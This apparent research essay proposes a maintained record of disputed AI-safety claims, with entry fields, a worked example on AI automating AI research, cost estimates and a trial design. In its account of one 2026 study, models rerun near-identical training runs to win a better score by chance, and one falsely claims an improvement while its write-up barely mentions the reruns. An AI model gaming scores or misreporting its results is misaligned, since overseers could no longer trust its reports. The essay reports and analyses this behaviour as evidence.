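A committee that needs a text most members can sign might accept that. It would be a more serious fault in a research record, because the majority can be wrong about a factual question, and later readers would need the minority's argument in full. A map can keep that argument as a separate entry with its own replies, which is one reason to tolerate the extra complexity.

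Some people would object to any such mediator. Sharoff also reports a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to take part in deliberation when AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. The respondents hadn't seen what a mediator could write, so a good example might change their minds. AI safety researchers are used to working with models, but those who study how models mislead people may be just as reluctant.

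### A wiki that Claude writes

The Longterm Wiki is a 2026 site with pages on AI safety cruxes and probability ranges. Its maker regards it as something between an official wiki and a personal project. Claude writes all the text, mostly through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. A basic page costs about $3 to $6 to produce, and a better one $10 to $30.

At those prices, a page for each of Horn's 801 arguments would cost about $2,400 to $24,000. Horn's team spent years on theirs. But if a specialist took half an hour to check each page, checking them all would take 400 hours, and many pages would need another check whenever new evidence appeared.

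The wiki's numbers need the most care because its maker warns that a percentage or letter grade without a citation may well be Claude's own guess. Such a rating can't be traced to evidence, and no person has to defend or revise it. Carlsmith's 5% estimate is useful in an argument partly because critics can ask him which premise he would change. A record of disagreement that mixes his estimate with a model's guesses has to label clearly which is which, or readers will quote both as expert opinion.

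A citation doesn't fully solve this. A page could cite Carlsmith's report for the 5% without mentioning that he later raised his estimate, and software that only checked whether the number matched its source would approve the page. The software would also have to check when someone gave an estimate, how they reached it, and whether they still hold it.

The wiki aims to represent roughly the median view among longtermists (people who give great weight to the distant future) and effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their resources). This is reasonable for introducing newcomers to the field but works less well for describing a dispute, because a median can hide almost all of the disagreement. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed enormously, and a page that gave only their median estimate would suggest a mild consensus that risk is low.

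### What cheap writing does not solve

A model can describe a researcher's argument accurately and still word it in a way she would reject. Soares wouldn't use Carlsmith's six premises as they stood, and he would probably have been no more willing if a model had written them. One remedy is to ask each author to approve the entries about her work. Approving entries takes far less effort than writing them, but an author with 200 claims on the map would need almost seven hours at two minutes per claim. If she doesn't reply, nobody can tell whether she agrees or is just busy.

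Producing text quickly with language models can also make it harder to get anyone to read it. Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found 23 tools that already use AI to support online discussions in *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes*. They describe how too many posts lead to repetition, because people who can't get an overview post ideas without noticing that someone else already has. A map that grows by a hundred pages a day could lead to the same repetition. Behrendt and colleagues add that an AI tool's usefulness depends on the platform's design as well as the software's performance.

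Anastasiou, De Moor and colleagues, who developed BCause, ran into a related problem. They distinguish a tool that individuals can use from one that is useful to a community, and report hurdles in two attempts to introduce BCause to real communities. Better extraction wouldn't necessarily have removed those hurdles. Debatepedia closed even though people had written thousands of pages for it by hand.

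Readers will see only a small part of a large map, so something has to choose what to show them first. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, treats this as an unsolved problem because people mean different things by a fair representation of a debate. Suppose 90 of 100 researchers approve one set of ten arguments and the other ten approve a different set. If a page shows the ten arguments with the most approvals, all ten will be ones the majority approved. If it gives each group space in proportion to its size, the minority will get one. Neither rule depends on how good the arguments are. A curator could instead show the best reply to each popular argument, whoever made it, but then someone has to judge which reply is best.

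Models also have to summarise disputes about the companies that made them. The Longterm Wiki has pages on the potential impact of Anthropic and of the OpenAI Foundation, and Anthropic's model wrote both. The pages may not be biased, but readers would have trouble telling if they were, because a slanted summary can consist entirely of true statements with real citations. A curator could have models from several companies write the same entry and examine the differences. This would help less with the question of whether anyone should build such models than with a dispute about one company, because all the companies have a similar interest in the answer.

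### "Has this been said before?"

Perhaps nobody needs to maintain a map. A researcher could give a chatbot her draft, let it search the literature, and ask whether anyone has made the argument before and what the best reply was. If she had written about chimpanzees and sudden jumps in intelligence, a good answer would lead her to Christiano's reply from 2018 and Yudkowsky's response from 2021. She wouldn't have to know that a map existed or guess which words its curator had chosen. The answer could also include an essay from last week that nobody had filed.

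This is a strong objection to building a large map, because searching on demand removes two of the obstacles that stopped earlier records from being useful: people had to find the right entry, and someone had to create entries that no one might ever want. It might also reach people who would never visit a separate site, since a writing program could run the search while they drafted, much as the questioning agent in *Guided Sensemaking* suggests relevant studies.

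When the chatbot says an argument has already been answered, the researcher can easily check by opening the passage, but it is much harder to trust the chatbot when it says there is no answer. If an argument has three important replies and the search has a 90% chance of finding each, independently of the others, it will find all three only about 73% of the time, and the researcher won't know whether it missed any. A tester could measure how often a model misses replies by collecting old arguments with known replies, rewording the arguments, and counting how many of the replies the model finds. This test would take less work than building a map, and it would show how much of a map the field still needs.

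Searching afresh for each question also wastes work, because the model has to find and combine the same fragments every time. In April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested having a model build a lasting wiki from a person's documents and revise it whenever a new document arrives. The journalist Newton, in *An LLM wiki changed how I work*, describes keeping one for his own reporting. *The case for an online encyclopedia managed by AI agents* argues similarly that, because many people ask the same questions, a powerful model could answer each one once and share the answer with the public, instead of everyone asking a weaker model separately.

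A shared wiki is much more useful in a dispute than a private one. Lena and Omar could each keep an excellent private wiki on AI risk and still talk past each other, because each would have a different summary of what the other believes. If they used the same page, either could point out a mistake in it, and the correction would still be there for the next reader. Omar wouldn't see a chatbot's answer to Lena, even if it were perfect.

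Search also can't recover what nobody has written down. A model can find every published reply to the argument that free models already offer comparable help, but unless Ines says so somewhere, it can't find out that this argument is her crux or that she gave it up after the lab's test. Yudkowsky and Christiano's 2021 exchange contains dozens of replies that software could now retrieve in seconds, but it doesn't list which ones either man accepted.

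## What would a working record of alignment cruxes need?

A record of cruxes would be worth maintaining mainly for information that no search can recover, such as which of an opponent's replies someone accepts. Most of the argument could stay in essays and papers. The record would store the claims that people's opinions depend on, who holds which view, and what would settle the disagreement.

### What an entry contains

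Each entry needs eight fields:

- Claim: one sentence with a date, and definitions of any terms that people use differently.
- Main question: the larger dispute that the claim bears on.
- Credences, each with a name and a date.
- Best argument each way, in words that people who hold it have approved.
- Resolution criterion, with a deadline and the name of whoever will judge.
- Evidence so far, including results that count against the popular view.
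- Status: open, narrowed, settled or withdrawn, with the name of whoever set it and how to challenge it.
- History: every change to the other fields, with the reason.

None of the earlier maps of the AI debate has all eight fields, since none lets people mark a point as settled. The fields are harder to fill in for a real claim than they look.

### One claim that turns out to be four

For example, the claim "AI can do AI research without human direction" matters because, if true, AI might advance its own development faster than people can check the results. The findings of three studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether it is true.

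The most favourable result comes from a test of how well models choose experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight problems in AI development, such as selecting training data, each with an automatic score to improve. Models and 24 human experts decided which experiments to run, while a separate AI system wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused one problem. On the other seven, it used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each. At that rate, it would take about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results varied between problems.

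*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that required a new idea. Two models each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor to invent a better way of training AI. Epoch compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the model claimed that it had. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's left it out.

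Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents no score to improve. Each agent got the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and $3,000 of model use, and the paper's authors then reviewed what it wrote. The agents did the engineering themselves, though nine of the eleven colleagues who had answered a question about this expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and they answered criticism mainly by claiming less.

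Anyone who counted these studies as votes would get one for the claim and two against. But people gave the AI different amounts of help in each study, so the results bear on different claims:

| Claim | What people supplied | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A. AI chooses experiments as efficiently as experts do | A problem and a score | True of the best model on the seven small problems it attempted |
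| B. AI invents training methods as good as recent human ones | A goal and a score | Two models failed on one method |
| C. AI answers an open research question well enough for a leading conference | A question | Agents failed on two questions |
| D. AI chooses problems worth solving | Nothing | No direct test in these studies |

The studies disagree partly because of timing. Kirgis and colleagues mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, which scored only 0.84 on Jaffe and Sherburn's test, below the experts. But newer models don't explain all of the disagreement. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a contest in which models tried to train a small language model in fewer steps. Fable 5 cut the number from 3,290 to 2,726, 82% of the way to the human record of 2,600, without a fundamentally new method. When Epoch asked the same model to invent such a method, it made no real improvement. In Jaffe and Sherburn's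 study, none of the 540 classified model submissions contained a component missing from the literature. Neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so the lack of inventions there may have more to do with the problems than with AI.

Only claim D is literally about research without human direction, and it has the least evidence. *TasteVal* deliberately supplied the problems. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark, also deliberately has a scientist set the direction, because a weak paper on a question the agent chose could reflect a poor idea, poor execution or both. The closest result is indirect. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

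A curator could keep splitting the claim. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. That is a good way to track progress, but few people in a dispute would give sixty credences. A workable rule is to split a claim only when the evidence points in different directions or when people who agree on one part disagree on another. The curator then marks the original claim "withdrawn" and links it to its four replacements, so anyone who quotes it later can find out why it was too vague.

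### The entry for claim C

Claim C shows most of the difficulties. Its history includes *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), which reports interviews with AI researchers about which parts of their work they expected AI to take over. The resolution criterion below is an illustration, and both sides would have to agree on it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | By the end of 2027, an AI agent given an open question in machine learning and at most a week can write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. |
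| Main question | How soon could AI speed up its own development faster than people can check it? |
| Credences | Median of twelve researchers in 2026 that an agent could already do this: 30%. Named credences for 2027: not yet collected. |
| Best argument for | Agents can already do the engineering, and their own AI reviewer never accepted a weak draft. Developers could use such reviews to train better judgement. |
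| Best argument against | Agents abandon good ideas too early and respond to criticism with caveats. More time or money wouldn't change that. |
| Resolution criterion | An independent group gives agents ten questions from unpublished papers. The claim is true if expert reviewers who don't know who wrote what accept at least five of the agents' papers. |
| Evidence | Kirgis and colleagues: two rejections. A rerun of one project with another model had similar faults. |
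| Status | Open |
| History | 2024: researchers told Owen that engineering was easier to automate than ideas. 2026: first tests. December 2026: split from a broader claim. |

Both arguments are paraphrased from Kirgis and colleagues, so a curator would still have to ask someone who holds each view whether the wording is fair. "Without help" also needs a definition, because the researchers fixed a software fault, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, and someone could reasonably call the last request direction.

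Forecasts about something else don't belong in the credence field, even if they are recent and come from named people. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, and that Benjamin Todd's extrapolation has Claude leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. Neither forecast is a probability for claim C, because a person could expect a large speed-up from better experiments alone and still think agents will write bad papers. It is better to leave the field blank and email the forecasters to ask for their probabilities.

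The criterion asks for blind reviewers because the reviewers in the 2026 study knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. It asks for ten questions because blind reviewing is inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments by a leading AI conference in which separate committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, so one acceptance would be weak evidence.

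A curator could wait for a company to announce a result instead of running a test. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave about a 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its thresholds for automated AI research by late 2027. That criterion is easy to check, but it partly measures what a company chooses to report.

### How strong is the evidence, and can anyone see it?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, already has a vocabulary for the evidence field. It rates evidence as limited, medium or robust and agreement as low, medium or high, then combines the two into a confidence level from very low to very high. It uses separate terms for probabilities: "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The evidence on claim C is limited because it comes from a handful of runs on two questions,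 and it would stay limited even if every researcher agreed about what those runs showed.

An AI safety record should print numerical probabilities beside the words it uses for them. In experiments that David Budescu and colleagues published in 2009, readers took the IPCC's probability terms to mean something much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and they came closer to the intended meanings when the numbers appeared beside the words.

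Some of the most important evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supplied the estimate that shortened many forecasts that November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

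A record could list such a finding with a note that outsiders can't check it. People could cite it as their reason for changing a credence, but it shouldn't settle a claim by itself. It would still deserve more weight than a company's word alone. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research and thought the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey about how people used the model.

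### Curators, money and approval

Each entry could have two curators who lean opposite ways on the main question. Neither would be someone whose views the entry records. Together they would draft the fields, ask for credences and decide the status. If they couldn't agree that a claim was settled, it would stay open, which is probably the right status for it.

The IPCC gets much of this work from volunteers. Its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors, who had to address 78,007 review comments, or about 333 each. Scientists accept this workload because governments read the result. A new record of AI safety cruxes would have no such readers, so it would have to pay its curators.

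A government institute is one possible funder. According to *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, the UK's AI Security Institute paid Epoch AI to explore why researchers' predictions about automated AI research differ. That was a single project, but a record needs money every year, preferably from several sources so that it can continue if one funder withdraws. AI companies could contribute to a common fund but shouldn't choose the curators, because many entries would be about them.

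People whose views appear in the record should approve only their own credences and the arguments attributed to them. The IPCC goes much further by having government delegates approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. This gives governments a stake in the text, but it also lets them bargain over sentences they dislike. A disputant with similar power could keep a lost point open indefinitely. If someone doesn't reply within a month, the curators could quote and link to a published passage and label the entry "unconfirmed".

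### When people would have to look

Most researchers won't visit a record out of curiosity, so it needs to come up at moments when they already have to explain themselves.

Grant decisions are the most promising place to use the record. Funders could ask applicants which open claim their project bears on and how each possible result would change their credence in it. Applicants already describe why their work matters, and funders can require an answer. Funders would have to accept "none of these", or the record would discourage work on questions nobody has thought to include.

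Peer reviewers could check whether a paper that relies on a disputed claim answers the best argument against it. This would be harder to enforce, and much of the AI safety debate takes place on blogs with no reviewers. Debate organisers could more easily send the entry to both speakers, ask for their credences a week ahead, and publish any changes afterwards. If Jane Street had done this for the 2011 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, people would have had less to argue about when they later tried to decide who had won.

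### How entries go out of date

Medical researchers have a similar problem with systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question. Kaveh Shojania and colleagues checked 100 of them in 2007. Half had needed updating within five and a half years, 23% within two years, and 7% by the day they were published.

One response is the living systematic review, which a team updates whenever important new evidence appears, often searching for it every month. Since this is a lot of work, the usual advice is to keep a review living only if the question matters for a decision, the existing evidence is uncertain and more research is on its way. The same conditions would make a good test for admitting a crux to the record, and maintainers could archive any entry that no longer meets them.

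AI evidence goes out of date faster than most medical evidence. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a result from a year ago may describe a model that nobody uses any more. Every entry should therefore name the models tested and carry an expiry date, perhaps six months after the last check. After that date, the page would show the status as "not current", and after a second missed check it would move to the archive with its history intact. If funding runs out, the record would then at least not present old conclusions as new ones.

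### What 100 cruxes would cost

Matthew Michelson and Katja Reuter estimated in 2019 that a systematic review costs about $141,000. An entry for a crux should be far cheaper, because the curators summarise arguments and results without reanalysing every study.

*TasteVal* offers a rough guide to expert time. Its human experts each spent 4 to 16 hours reviewing the literature before they started, and Jaffe and Sherburn value the experts' time at $119 an hour. The other figures below are assumptions.

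| Work on one crux | Hours |
|---|---|
| Read the literature and draft the arguments | 16 |
| Word the claim and decide whether to split it | 6 |
| Agree a resolution criterion | 4 |
| Correspond with ten disputants, an hour each | 10 |
| Check by the other curator | 4 |
| **Total to create** | **40** |
| Monthly search for new evidence, an hour each time | 12 |
| Two substantial revisions a year | 10 |
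| Collect credences again | 3 |
| Deal with complaints | 3 |
| **Total upkeep each year** | **28** |

Creating 100 entries would take 4,000 hours. If the curators add them steadily over the first year, they will also do about half a year's upkeep, bringing the total to 5,400 hours, or $643,000. After that, upkeep would take 2,800 hours a year and cost $333,000. At 1,600 working hours per person per year, the work would need three to four people in the first year and about two after that. The dollar figures exclude software, offices and management.

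If language models halved the time spent on reading and monthly searches, the curators would save 800 hours creating the record and 600 hours a year maintaining it. That would be useful, but they would spend most of the remaining hours choosing words and dealing with people.

The estimate is most likely to be wrong about splitting. If every crux split into four, as the one about AI research did, and each extra entry took half as long as the original, creating the entries would take 10,000 hours instead of 4,000. The budget also doesn't include running any tests. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours designing and building each of their problems before anyone attempted it.

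Disputants would also have to give time. With ten people for each of 100 cruxes, there would be 1,000 requests. If 100 specialists shared them evenly and each request took half an hour, each specialist would spend five hours in the first year. That seems bearable, although the best-known people would get far more than their share.

### Bad framings and powerful curators

The most serious objection is that a record could make a bad question permanent. Soares rejected the way Carlsmith divided up the case for AI risk, and was free to write his own version. If funders had asked every applicant to say which of Carlsmith's six premises their project addressed, applicants who saw the problem differently would have had to describe it in his terms.

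Even apparently neutral wording can do this. Kirgis and colleagues call one of the agents' faults a lack of creative problem solving, but some co-authors think the agents were locked into early beliefs or too short-sighted. An entry worded as "When will AI be creative enough to do research?" would favor one side of that disagreement, and researchers might spend years trying to measure creativity as a result.

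The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of words. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' efficiency has been doubling every three months, much faster than before December 2025. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled steadily about every 15 months, with no acceleration. A curator who chooses one of these measures for the resolution criterion therefore largely decides whether the claim "AI's research skill is accelerating" is judged true.

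This is real power, and better software won't remove it. Replacing the curators with models would hide the power more than reduce it, and in METR's November tests, models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some rules would help. Any two named researchers could add a rival framing, which would appear beside the original with its own criterion. Curators would serve fixed terms and publish a reason for each change of status, and someone outside the project would hear appeals. A funder could also ask applicants whether they had read an entry, without requiring them to accept its wording.

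People could still exploit these rules. A company with many employees could sponsor rival framings until an entry it found inconvenient became unreadable. This is a reason to start small, with claims about measurable facts, and to leave questions such as whether an AI has goals to essays until people agree on what those questions mean.

### A trial that could fail

The whole proposal assumes that people argue differently when replies to their arguments are easy to find. A trial could test this before anyone pays for 100 entries.

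The organisers would choose 60 cruxes that people are actively writing about and randomly assign 20 to each of three conditions:

1. Record: curators maintain a full entry.
2. Prose: curators with the same number of hours maintain an ordinary article on the same arguments, without separate fields, credences or statuses.
3. Search only: nobody adds anything.

Authors in every condition could use chatbots and search engines as usual, so the record would have to be better than the tools they already have. The prose condition matters because a record might outperform search alone thanks to a diligent curator rather than its structure. Assigning cruxes to conditions is more practical than assigning people, since researchers talk to one another and would share the links. Some influence would still spread between related cruxes, making the record look less useful than it is.

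Before the trial, independent specialists would list the known arguments and replies for all 60 cruxes and keep the lists private. After the 18-month trial, coders who don't know the condition would read essays and papers on each crux, with any links to the record or the articles removed. The main outcome would be how often an author who uses an argument with a known reply addresses that reply. The author would have to accept the reply, rebut it or explain why it doesn't apply, and a bare citation wouldn't count.

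The organisers should also measure whether people who change a credence cite evidence, whether anyone reopens a settled point without adding something new, and how many hours the curators and disputants spend. A follow-up two years later would especially help answer the question about reopened points, because no earlier trial with maps lasted long enough to do so.

Suppose authors using search alone address the known reply 30% of the time. The record would fail if it didn't raise that figure by at least ten percentage points. Even if it met that target, it would fail if fewer than half of the invited disputants had approved or corrected their entries within six months, because it wouldn't state their views in words they accept.

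With 300 texts in each condition, chance would sometimes produce the wrong verdict. If texts on the same crux are slightly similar (a correlation of 0.05), a record that raised the rate to 45% would miss the ten-point target about one time in six, and a record with no effect would reach it about one time in fifty. Those error rates are acceptable for deciding whether to spend several hundred thousand dollars a year.

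The trial would take about 5,100 hours: 3,300 for the curators, 960 for the specialists' lists and 900 for two coders to spend half an hour each on every text. That is nearly as much work as the first year of the full record, but it could save the work of every later year. If the prose articles did as well as the record, funders should pay the curators to write those instead.
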